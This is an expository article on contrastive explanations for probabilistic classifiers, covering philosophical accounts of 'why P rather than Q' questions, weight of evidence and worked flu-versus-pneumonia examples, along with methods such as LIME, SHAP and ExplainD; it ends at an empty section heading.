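# Contrastive explanations for probabilistic classifiers: evidence against the runner-up class and how it is evaluated

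## Classifier probabilities and the question "why this class rather than that one?"

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" In machine learning, the question is usually about a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. If a doctor asks why a diagnostic program labelled a patient's illness as flu rather than pneumonia, a contrastive explanation identifies whatever in the patient's record favours flu over pneumonia. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, notes that MYCIN, an early medical expert system, already let users ask why it had not done something else. Contrastive explanation came back in the late 2010s with the revival of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable.

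A probabilistic classifier gives every possible class a probability for a given input, and the probabilities add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, and the class with the second highest is the runner-up. If a classifier gives flu 0.89, pneumonia 0.10 and allergy 0.01, flu is the predicted class and pneumonia is the runner-up, but a doctor cannot tell from these probabilities how the classifier arrived at them.

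Part of the difficulty is that the classifier outputs a posterior, the probability of the class given the input, which combines two things. One is the prior, or base rate, which is how probable the class was before seeing the input, such as how common flu is among a clinic's patients. The other is how well the input fits the class. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, object to explanations that present only posteriors, because people are known to reason poorly about the combination. Psychologists call the usual mistake the base rate fallacy. People, including domain experts, see a symptom that fits a rare disease well and forget that the disease is rare.

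The same paper also criticizes attributions. An attribution is a set of numbers measuring how much each feature of the input contributed to an output, and the popular methods compute it only for the predicted class. In Miller's example of what can go wrong, a program correctly labels a picture of a crow. An attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, all of which fit a crow. But someone who asks why the program chose crow rather than magpie already knows that the animal is a bird. Magpies also have beaks and feathers, and differ from crows in being partly white.

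The beak is supporting evidence because it raises the score of the predicted class, whatever it does to the scores of the other classes. The absence of white plumage is discriminating evidence because it favours the predicted class over a named alternative. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because a feature is often both.

### The contrastive question in philosophy

Philosophers were arguing over the same point decades earlier. Miller retells a story that Alan Garfinkel used in 1981, in which a journalist asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leaving them alone.

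At about the same time, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen generalized the point. On his account, a why-question asks why P, the topic, is true in contrast to the other members of X, a set of alternatives called the contrast class. Whoever asks the question assumes that P is true and that everything else in X is false.

A person asking why a classifier chose one class may have a different contrast class in mind from the list of labels the classifier can output. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods and a user who asks why it did not label an eight-legged animal as an octopus. There is no evidence to cite, because octopus is not one of the program's classes.

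The right answer depends on which alternative the person has in mind. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the case of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than another country that had the same drought. The government's failure to stock reserves of food might explain that. Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The literature on classifiers has adopted both terms, where the fact is the predicted class and the foil is the class it is compared with, which may be the runner-up but doesn't have to be.

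Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain something is to give its cause. Because nearly everything has many causes, Lipton uses the Difference Condition to choose among them. Under this condition, a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" names a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" among the things that led to Q not happening.

The everyday example comes from another philosopher, David Lewis, who visited Monash University in Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him and Oxford didn't. The invitation meets the condition because it is a cause of his going to Monash, and the history of his not going to Oxford contains no corresponding invitation. His wish to see good friends was also a cause of the trip, but it doesn't meet the condition because he had good friends in Oxford too.

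Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, that an explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lipton objected with a case in which both Monash and Oxford had sent invitations. The Monash invitation still passes Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains the choice. The Difference Condition rules it out because Oxford's invitation is a corresponding event.

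Lipton considered the condition incomplete. It gives no general account of what makes an event "corresponding" (Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is also an absence, but it explains nothing about Oxford). It doesn't cover cases with several differences, some favoring one outcome and some the other. It also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. The last two gaps matter a good deal for classifiers, because an input usually has many features that rarely all favor the same class, and because someone who asks why a program predicted flu rather than pneumonia is asking about only one patient. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use the foil class itself in place of the missing case, asking how often a finding like this would occur if the patient had pneumonia.

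Miller distinguishes this kind of question from "why flu this time but pneumonia last time?", which compares two real patients. Clinicians ask that second kind too. In a study of AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care that Miller cites, some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar presentations but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

### Do people really ask contrastive questions?

Some philosophers doubted that any of this was needed. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary why-question about a compound fact, "P and not Q". One could then answer it by explaining P and noting that P ruled Q out. This has some appeal for a classifier because its probabilities must sum to one, so an explanation of why flu received 0.89 also accounts for the other classes having only 0.11 to share. Lipton replied that if contrastive explanation worked this way, anything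 that explained a fact against one incompatible foil would explain it against all of them. But a runner's steroids can explain why he beat a clean rival without explaining why he beat another who had also taken them. Similarly, the classifier's arithmetic doesn't show which findings kept pneumonia in particular down at 0.10.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a milder objection from David-Hillel Ruben. He doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive, and argued that even if they are, traditional theories of explanation can account for this, so the turn to contrastive theories is interesting but unnecessary. The paper grants that the usefulness of contrastive theories is still disputed, but recommends them for AI, partly because an explanation of one particular case is easier to produce than a complete account of how a model works.

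Miller did the most to bring this idea into AI, arguing from a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The survey's main conclusion is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than simply why P happened. They often leave Q unsaid because the listener can usually guess it. Miller gives two reasons for taking this seriously. People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, so the foil, Q, is what they expected, and it points to what they don't understand. A contrastive answer is also less work for everyone, since the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not the causes they share.

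Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil and are about plain facts. People ask these out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when an event was unexpected.

The survey's evidence is about how people explain things to one another. This is a sensible source of ideas, but it does not show that contrastive explanations help people understand a classifier's output or make better decisions with it. Miller writes that people seem "cognitively wired" for such explanations, and his conclusion that laypeople will therefore find them more intuitive is an inference that needs to be tested. The nearest thing to direct evidence in the survey is a series of user studies by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who found that people using context-aware applications often asked "why not?" questions, though this does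 not show which answers help them.

Miller also found that people are less satisfied by explanations that cite probabilities or statistical generalisations than by those that cite causes. This fits poorly with much of the later technical work. A defender of probabilistic explanations can reply that they explain the program's output, not the patient's illness, and that the patient's findings typed into the program do cause its output, though readers may not keep the output and the illness apart.

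When a person asks only "why flu?", a contrastive system has to ask for a foil or guess one. Lipton showed that answering "why flu rather than not flu?" amounts to listing all the causes of the fact, which gives up the brevity that made the contrastive question attractive. The runner-up is a natural guess instead. A numerical example is the easiest way to see how much this choice matters.

### Log-odds and the weight of evidence

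The odds between two classes are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds are zero when the two classes are equally probable, positive when the class in the numerator is more probable, and negative when the other class is more probable.

Take a class h, a rival class h′ and some evidence e. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of each class:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

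P(h′ | e) = P(e | h′) × P(h′) / P(e)

Divide the first line by the second, so that P(e) cancels, and take logarithms:

log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability under one class to its probability under the other. The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good considered the topic "almost as important as that of probability itself".

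Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a method of explaining classifiers on this identity. It suits this purpose because the weight of evidence compares h with a rival h′, and the explainer can choose a single class, a group of classes, or everything other than h as the rival. The prior has a separate term, so a reader can see how much of the result was there before the evidence. The weight is also a sum with one term for each piece of evidence, so differences that favour h add to the total and those that favour h′ subtract from it.

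### One patient, three comparisons

Suppose a classifier has three classes (flu, pneumonia and allergy) and uses three findings. The patient has a fever and a cough but brings up no sputum (mucus from the lungs). The numbers in the table are invented, and the classifier treats the findings as independent given the class.

| | Flu | Pneumonia | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
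| Probability of fever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Probability of cough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of no sputum | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Posterior after all three findings | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying down each column. Flu comes to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1944, pneumonia to 0.0216 and allergy to 0.00228. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the posteriors. Flu is the predicted class and pneumonia the runner-up, even though allergy had by far the highest prior.

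The explanation for why the classifier chose flu depends on which rival class flu is compared with. The next table gives the terms of the identity for three choices of rival, in natural logarithms, with the weight of each finding calculated separately. A weight of 0.69 means that the finding is twice as probable under flu as under the rival, and 1.10 means three times as probable.

| | Flu against "not flu" | Flu against pneumonia | Flu against allergy |
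|---|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | −0.85 | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Fever | 1.82 | 0 | 3.81 |
| Cough | 1.03 | 0 | 1.39 |
| No sputum | 0.05 | 1.10 | −0.05 |
| Posterior log-odds | 2.10 | 2.20 | 4.45 |

The fever is the strongest evidence for flu against "not flu". A patient with flu has a fever with probability 0.9, and a patient without flu has one with probability of about 0.146, giving a ratio of 6.18 and a weight of 1.82. The cough has the next largest weight, and the lack of sputum has a weight near zero. An explanation built on this column would give the doctor the fever and the cough as the reasons the program chose flu.

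That explanation doesn't show why the classifier chose flu rather than pneumonia. Fever and cough are each exactly as probable under pneumonia as under flu, so both have a weight of zero. Only the missing sputum separates the two diseases. It is three times as probable under flu, which gives it a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. The prior adds another 1.10 because flu was three times as common as pneumonia. So half of the classifier's preference for flu over pneumonia does not depend on this patient's findings. If the two diseases had been equally common, the same findings would have left flu ahead by three to one instead of nine to one.

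On its own, the fever raises the probability of flu from 0.30 to 0.73, more than either of the other findings does. It also raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.24, so flu remains three times as likely as pneumonia. The fever is therefore strong evidence for flu but does not help distinguish it from pneumonia, the runner-up. It nearly rules out allergy, as the last column shows.

The entries in the "not flu" column add up to 2.05, but the posterior log-odds are 2.10. The three findings weigh 2.90 in total when taken one at a time and 2.94 when taken together. The findings are independent within each class, but "not flu" combines two classes whose relative probabilities change as the evidence comes in, and this causes the discrepancy, not rounding. Before any findings, a patient without flu is six times as likely to have an allergy as pneumonia. After the fever, pneumonia is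 seven and a half times as likely as allergy, so "not flu" mostly means pneumonia and a cough is no longer very surprising.

The formula that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use allows for this by weighing each finding in light of those before it. In the order fever, cough, no sputum, the weights are 1.82, 0.09 and 1.03, which do sum to 2.94. The absence of sputum, which had almost no weight before, is now the second most important finding, even though the patient and the classifier are the same. If it comes first in the order, its weight falls back to 0.05. When the rival is a mixture of classes, a finding's weight can therefore depend on its place in the order. In this example, the order doesn't matter when the rival is pneumonia alone, because a single class has no mixture to shift.

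### Four views of what the doctor should see

Researchers disagree about which of these answers the doctor should get. Some think an explanation should give only the support for the predicted class, here the fever and the cough. Others think the doctor needs the evidence against the runner-up, here the missing sputum and the prior. A third group would let the doctor choose the foil, since a doctor who had expected an allergy gains little from hearing about pneumonia. A fourth group favors a counterfactual explanation, which states what would change the prediction: if this patient had been bringing up sputum, the classifier would have chosen pneumonia. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate counterfactual and contrastive explanations, which do blur together when there are only two classes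 but are distinct when there are more.

These views differ on three questions. The first is correctness, or whether the explanation describes what the classifier actually does rather than merely looking sensible. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the flu example, but a neural network with millions of parameters has no such table, and an explanation of its output can seem plausible to a doctor and still be wrong about the network. The second is usefulness, or whether the explanation helps its reader understand the classifier or decide when to overrule it, which even a correct explanation may not do. The third is actionability, or how far the explanation helps an expert decide what to do next. A doctor who learns that the choice between flu and pneumonia depended on the sputum can ask the patient about it again or order a chest X-ray, but nobody can check the other half of the explanation,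 a prior of 0.1 for pneumonia, at the bedside.

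## The case for explaining the predicted class alone

The simplest answer to "why flu?" lists whatever raised the probability of flu and leaves out the other diseases. Most attribution methods work this way, and the main argument for them is practical, since nobody has to choose a foil. A classifier with a thousand classes has 999 possible foils for every prediction, and a system that always picks the runner-up will sometimes pick a class its user never considered. A hospital that explains only the predicted class can store one explanation with each prediction, which can be read by a doctor who expected an allergy, a doctor who expected pneumonia, or an auditor who had no alternative in mind.

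With only two classes, there is no foil to choose. The log-odds of A against B are the log-odds of B against A with the sign reversed, so whatever supports one class counts against the other by the same amount. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and Atheism. A single bar chart shows which words favour each class. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts not used in training, but the chart showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief.

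The same paper has some of the best evidence that such explanations help people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The participants didn't need a foil to see that snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf. However, this classifier had only two classes, and anybody would recognise its flaw once it was pointed out.

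### Evidence drawn as bars

Explanations of this kind are older than LIME. From 2002, biologists could get them from Proteome Analyst, a University of Alberta website that predicted the properties of proteins. Its developers later generalised the explanations into a framework called ExplainD, which works for any additive classifier. A classifier is additive if its score for each class is a sum with a separate term for each feature. Logistic regression is already additive. Proteome Analyst used naive Bayes, which, like the flu classifier, multiplies probabilities. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

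Szafron, Greiner and colleagues chose logarithms in *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications* because people find it hard to see how much each factor contributes to a product, but can easily compare sums drawn as bars. Each class gets a horizontal bar with coloured segments for each of five selected features, for all the remaining features together, and for the prior. The logarithms are to base 2, so a class whose bar is one unit longer is twice as probable.

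One example is a protein from the bacterium *E. coli*, whose features are keywords from database entries on similar proteins. The bar for "transport and binding proteins" is about 45 units long and the bar for the runner-up, "cellular processes", is about 43, which makes the first class roughly four times as probable (0.774 against 0.188). The keyword "inner membrane" adds 8.1 units to the first bar and 5.4 to the second. This difference of 2.7 is larger than the whole gap between the bars, so the other features must favour the runner-up on balance.

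A segment's length is informative mainly in comparison with the same feature's segment in another bar. The keyword "magnesium" adds 7.2 units to the class "energy metabolism" and 8.2 to a class for the metabolism of fats. The second segment is longer because the fat-metabolism class is much rarer, even though fewer of its proteins in the training data had the keyword (7, against 13 for energy metabolism).

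Szafron and colleagues arranged their explanations by the questions users ask, in the order they usually ask them:

1. Which class is most likely, and how "close" are the others?
2. What evidence contributed to the decision?
3. If the evidence supported several classes, how did the classifier weigh it?
4. Where in the training data did the evidence come from?
5. How did the system compute the features from the raw data?

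The first and third questions are already about the other classes. ExplainD also selected its five features by how far each favoured the predicted class over all the others, and a separate graph compared the predicted class with the runner-up, or any other class, feature by feature. So although ExplainD draws the support for each class separately, its users could also see the contrast between classes.

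Biologists used Proteome Analyst because sequencing was producing thousands of new proteins, too many to annotate by hand. The site predicted a protein's general function and where in the cell it works, and biologists could train their own classifiers without programming. One such classifier sorted 78 potassium-channel proteins into four families. It made three errors in its first test, one of which turned out to be a wrong label in the training data. The explanations repeatedly helped to find label errors. A colleague of the developers was examining why the system had classified an *E. coli* protein as it did when he or she found that three yeast proteins in the training set were mislabeled.

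*Proteome Analyst*, a 2003 technical report by Szafron, Lu and colleagues, gives an accuracy of 78.8% for naive Bayes on yeast proteins and 95.2% for a neural network. The developers kept naive Bayes, despite its lower accuracy, because they could explain its predictions. They argued that biologists need to be able to find the errors that even the best classifier makes.

In their 2004 journal article, *Proteome Analyst*, Szafron, Lu and colleagues wrote that the explanation feature "shows why one prediction is chosen over another". *Computational and experimental approaches to chart the Escherichia coli cell-envelope-associated proteome*, a later review of research on *E. coli* proteins, also singled out the feature's value for proteins with conflicting predicted locations. Both descriptions concern the contrast between classes, but neither is a test of whether that contrast helped. The Proteome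 Analyst site has since closed, and SciCrunch's registry of research tools listed it as out of service in October 2025.

### Removing one feature at a time

ExplainD needs an additive classifier. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a method for any classifier that outputs probabilities. It measures how much the probability of the class changes when the value of one feature is removed. Few classifiers accept a missing value, and retraining the classifier without the feature usually takes too much computation. The method therefore tries each possible value of the feature and averages the resulting predictions, weighted by how common each value is.

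Write p for the probability of the class with the feature and q for its probability without it. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three ways to measure the change:

Probability difference = p − q

Information difference = log₂ p − log₂ q

Weight of evidence = log₂ [p / (1 − p)] − log₂ [q / (1 − q)]

A positive result means that the feature supports the class, and a negative one means that it counts against it. For the flu patient, p is 0.891, and removing each finding in turn gives these results:

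| Finding removed | Probability of flu without it | Probability difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.610 | 0.280 | 0.55 | 2.38 |
| Cough | 0.864 | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| No sputum | 0.744 | 0.147 | 0.26 | 1.49 |

All three measures rank the findings the same way here, but they behave differently when a class is nearly certain. A finding that moves a class from 0.98 to 0.999 barely changes the probability but multiplies the odds by about 20. The weight of evidence is the same quantity as before, with "not flu" as the rival class and logarithms to base 2. In natural logarithms, 1.49 becomes 1.03, which matches the weight of the missing sputum when it came last in the order, because removing a finding always gives the weight it would have if it came last.

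Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method to images. They removed square patches rather than single pixels and filled each gap with samples based on the surrounding pixels. A patch of plain sky therefore gets little credit, because it is easy to predict from its surroundings. In a photograph that a network labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face supported the label and parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body was most likely evidence for the runner-up, "white wolf". The map for "cockatoo" shows that the body lowered the score, but it does not show the connection to "white wolf".

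### LIME and SHAP

Removing one feature at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either of two words is enough to make a classifier label an email as spam, removing only one leaves the label unchanged, so both words appear irrelevant. LIME and SHAP, the best-known attribution methods, vary many features at once.

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and using only a few features. This linear model approximates the probability of one class, and its weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues specify in a footnote to their paper that, when there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately.

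*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also explains a single output. SHAP starts from the average output when no features are known, adds the features one by one and records how much each changes the expected output. Since the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes to rely on it as much or more. LIME is also additive, and with the right weights on its altered copies it produces Shapley values too.

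For the flu patient, averaging the weights for flu against "not flu" over all six orders gives the fever 1.74, the cough 0.65 and the missing sputum 0.55, which add up to the full 2.94. A finding's weight no longer depends on its place in the order. However, the cough now gets more weight than the missing sputum, even though the cough does not help distinguish flu from pneumonia.

### Close classes and near-identical heatmaps

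The main objection to explaining the predicted class alone is that the same features may support several close classes, as the fever did for flu and pneumonia.

Xie, Li and colleagues give a clearer example in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*. They ran GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on a photograph of a screwdriver, and it gave "screwdriver" a probability of 0.49 and "syringe" 0.38. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that raise a class's score, produced almost identical heatmaps for the two classes. A user who saw only the "screwdriver" heatmap could not tell that the same regions supported "syringe" nearly as well.

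A defender of single-class explanations can reply that the user should see both heatmaps. Ribeiro and colleagues made a separate LIME explanation for each of three labels that Google's Inception network gave a photograph: "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which gives some insight into why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Separate explanations work well when the labels refer to different objects, such as a guitar and a dog. Xie and colleagues agree that two heatmaps are better than one even for the screwdriver, because the user at least learns that the network has trouble telling the two classes apart.

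A user who sees a separate heatmap for each of two classes still does not learn what distinguishes the classes. Xie and colleagues argue that someone given the two heatmaps and the two labels unpaired would find it virtually impossible to match them. Zintgraf and colleagues had already found that when they explained a network's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities), the maps for its top three classes, all kinds of elephant, looked alike. When they explained the probabilities instead, the maps differed, and the ears stood out as the crucial difference. Probabilities must sum to one, so explaining one of them already brings in the other classes to some extent, as later work proved.

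The screwdriver's probabilities show how little there is to see in a pair of separate maps. The difference between two logits, called the margin, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and for 0.49 and 0.38 it is only about 0.25. Suppose that the logits were 10.25 for "screwdriver" and 10.00 for "syringe", and that only two parts of the picture contributed to them (these numbers are invented, apart from the margin):

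| | Screwdriver | Syringe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 5.25 | 4.50 | +0.75 |
| Shaft | 5.00 | 5.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | 10.25 | 10.00 | +0.25 |

Both heatmaps would colour the handle and the shaft strongly, because both contribute a lot to both classes. The last column decides between the classes, and a reader would have to work it out by comparing shades of red across two pictures. Programs often make this harder by scaling each heatmap to its own maximum. Users of Proteome Analyst could do the subtraction by eye, since its segments had names and shared an axis. When Xie and colleagues subtracted one heatmap from the other, the handle stood out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

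## Evidence against the runner-up in models that compute likelihoods

Some classifiers, such as the flu program, store the probability of each finding under each class, called a likelihood. Anyone with access to these likelihoods can calculate the weight of evidence against the runner-up directly, without subtracting one heatmap from another.

### From code-breaking to medicine

Alan Turing used the idea for code-breaking at Bletchley Park in 1941, where Good worked with him. Turing named the unit of evidence the ban after Banbury, the town where the code-breakers' score sheets were printed. One ban multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban, or a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. The flu patient's lack of sputum provides nearly five decibans of evidence against pneumonia.

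Peirce's 1878 version contained a mistake, although Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed about what it was. Good pointed out that people were using weight of evidence, now often treated as part of information theory, long before Claude Shannon's work. He expected that juries, detectives and doctors would one day express their judgments in weights of evidence.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended the idea to machine-learning researchers at NeurIPS. His *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018) includes a score sheet from GLADYS, a program that interviewed patients with stomach pain. One patient's starting score was −8, because only 30% of patients had peptic ulcers. The patient's answers then gave 28 points for an ulcer, including 4 for smoking and 4 for pain that food relieved, and 12 points against, 8 of them because the trouble had lasted less than a year. The points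 are natural log-odds multiplied by about ten, so the final score of 8 corresponds to a 68% probability of an ulcer.

The GLADYS sheet separates the prior from the evidence and lists the evidence for and against an ulcer. However, it only compares "ulcer" with "no ulcer", so a doctor who suspects gallstones can't tell from it which answers count against gallstones.

### Ruling out classes in steps

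Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want an explanation to account for every class that the classifier rejected, including the runner-up. A separate comparison with each of 999 rivals would be unreadable, so their 2021 algorithm rules classes out in groups:

1. Start with all the classes.
2. Choose a smaller set that contains the predicted class. The other classes are the ones to rule out now.
3. Show the prior log-odds of the chosen set against the others.
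4. Show the weight of evidence of each feature, or of each group of related features, for the chosen set against the others.
5. Discard the others and repeat from step 2 until only the predicted class is left.

A medical program might first explain why it ranked viral diseases above bacterial ones, and then why it ranked flu above the other viral diseases.

Write h for the chosen set, h′ for the classes to rule out, and e₁ to eₙ for the features. The weights in each round come from the chain rule of probability:

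woe(h / h′ : e) = Σᵢ log [P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h) / P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h′)]

For the flu patient, the algorithm needs two rounds:

| | Round 1: flu or pneumonia against allergy | Round 2: flu against pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds | −0.41 | 1.10 |
| Fever | 3.81 | 0 |
| Cough | 1.39 | 0 |
| No sputum | −0.24 | 1.10 |
| Posterior log-odds | 4.55 | 2.20 |

In the first round, the doctor learns that the fever and the cough rule out an allergy, although allergies are more common than the other two diseases together. The missing sputum counts slightly against flu or pneumonia here, because 95% of allergy patients have no sputum, compared with 75% of the other two groups combined. In the second round, the fever and the cough no longer count, and the missing sputum and the prior contribute equally.

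Multiplying the probabilities from the two rounds gives the classifier's probability of flu. Log-odds of 4.55 correspond to a probability of 0.990 that the patient has flu or pneumonia. Log-odds of 2.20 correspond to a probability of 0.9 that it is flu, if it is one of those two. The product is 0.891.

If the classes have a natural grouping, such as viral and bacterial, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise it gives each candidate set U a score and picks the highest:

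Score(U) = woe(U / the rest : e) − R(U)

R is a penalty between 0 and 1 that grows as the size of U moves away from half of the remaining classes. Even splits keep the explanation short, since repeated halving reduces a thousand classes to one in about ten rounds. With three classes, every split is equally uneven, so the choice depends only on the weight of evidence. This is 4.96 for {flu, pneumonia} against allergy, 2.94 for flu against the other two, and 0.01 for {flu, allergy} against pneumonia. The first split has the highest weight, which gives the table above.

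Scoring every set is practical only for small problems. Ten classes give 511 candidate sets, but a thousand classes give a number of sets with more than 300 digits. Someone then has to supply a grouping or search only a few of the sets.

When there are many features, the algorithm can be set to show only those whose weight is above 2 or below −2, a rule of thumb that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues take from Good. In natural logarithms, a weight of 2 means that the finding is 7.4 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. For the flu patient, this threshold would leave only the fever in the first round and nothing in the second, which would hide the lack of sputum from the doctor, the only finding that separates flu from pneumonia. A threshold proportional to each round's total would keep that finding.

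### A runner-up that is merely rare

With real data, too, the prior can account for half of a class's lead. For interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to sort news articles into six sections. It gave one article a probability of 0.75 for "business", and their tool explained this in three rounds:

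| | Prior log-odds | Weight of evidence | Posterior log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media or world against entertainment, lifestyle or technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Business or social media against world | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Business against social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

In the last round, slightly more than half of the lead of "business" over "social media" comes from the prior, because the training data had about 2.7 times as many business articles. An attribution for "business" alone would not show this.

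Evidence can also outweigh a prior. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2019) explained why a classifier had called a breast tumour malignant. The prior and the cells' radius and area all counted slightly against malignancy, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted very strongly in favour.

In other cases the prior outweighs evidence that favours the runner-up. Suppose flu were thirty times as common as pneumonia, instead of three times, and the patient was bringing up sputum. Sputum is seven times as probable under pneumonia (0.7 against 0.1), but the classifier would still predict flu, by odds of 30 to 7. The correct explanation is that the evidence favours pneumonia but pneumonia is much rarer than flu. The prediction would look like a mistake to a doctor who saw only the evidence.

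A separate prior is useful because the doctor can replace it. On a ward where pneumonia is as common as flu, the doctor can set the prior log-odds to zero and add the same weights. Choosing the right prior takes judgment. In Good's example of a criminal trial, the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the accused is treated as a random person in the world than if the accused is known to live in the town where the crime took place. Replacing only the prior also assumes that the likelihoods stay the same. They may change, since pneumonia patients on a ward are probably sicker than those at a walk-in clinic and may bring up sputum more often.

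A simpler approach is to assume that all classes are equally probable beforehand, as Harold Jeffreys did in his work on statistical tests. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) makes the same assumption when explaining how a program infers an agent's goal from its actions. Under this assumption, the weight of evidence equals the posterior log-odds. But the flu program's priors are unequal, so assuming equal priors would attribute all 2.20 of flu's lead over pneumonia to the patient's findings, twice their actual weight.

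Ruling out classes in groups can also hide the fact that a class lost only because it is rare. If we add to the flu program an infection that affects one patient in 10,000 and causes exactly the same findings as flu, and reduce the prior for allergy to make room, the program has four classes. The penalty then favours splits into two and two, and the best-scoring split is {flu, pneumonia} against {allergy, rare infection}. Every finding, including the fever, is as probable under the infection as under flu, so the odds of 3,000 to 1 for flu over the infection come entirely from the prior. But the fever gets a weight of 3.80 in this round, because allergy patients are so numerous that they determine the likelihoods of the whole group. A doctor would wrongly conclude from this weight that the fever is evidence against the rare infection.

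A defender of the algorithm could answer that a medical grouping would have put the infection with flu and pneumonia, and that a later round would then have shown the truth. This is a good reason to let doctors choose the groups, especially when missing a rare disease would be dangerous.

### Order and independence

When one side of a comparison is a mixture of classes, a finding's weight can depend on its place in the order, as the comparison of flu with "not flu" showed. In the flu patient's two rounds, every finding has the same weight in any order. A fever is equally probable under flu and pneumonia, and so is a cough, so the weights don't change as the balance between the two diseases shifts during the first round. This is a coincidence of the example, and the problem would return if the grouped diseases were less similar.

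If findings depend on one another, the order in which they are considered affects their weights, even when comparing two single classes. Chills usually come with a fever, so whichever is considered first gets most of the weight and the other adds little. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest using any known dependencies between features to choose the order, and otherwise ordering the features at random or by weight. Averaging over all orders, as SHAP does, would avoid this choice but require many more likelihoods.

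A naive Bayes classifier has no such difficulty because it treats the findings as independent given the class, so it counts both the fever and the chills in full. If the classifier being explained is naive Bayes, the explanation is correct, because the classifier does count the same evidence twice. The double counting is an error in the explanation if naive Bayes is only an approximation to another kind of classifier.

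Counting evidence twice also makes a classifier overconfident. Spiegelhalter described a hospital trial of a naive Bayes program for acute abdominal pain, with more than 5,000 patients. He called the program overconfident because fewer than half of its appendicitis diagnoses were correct. Dependence among the symptoms may well have been one reason for the overconfidence.

### Classifiers without likelihoods

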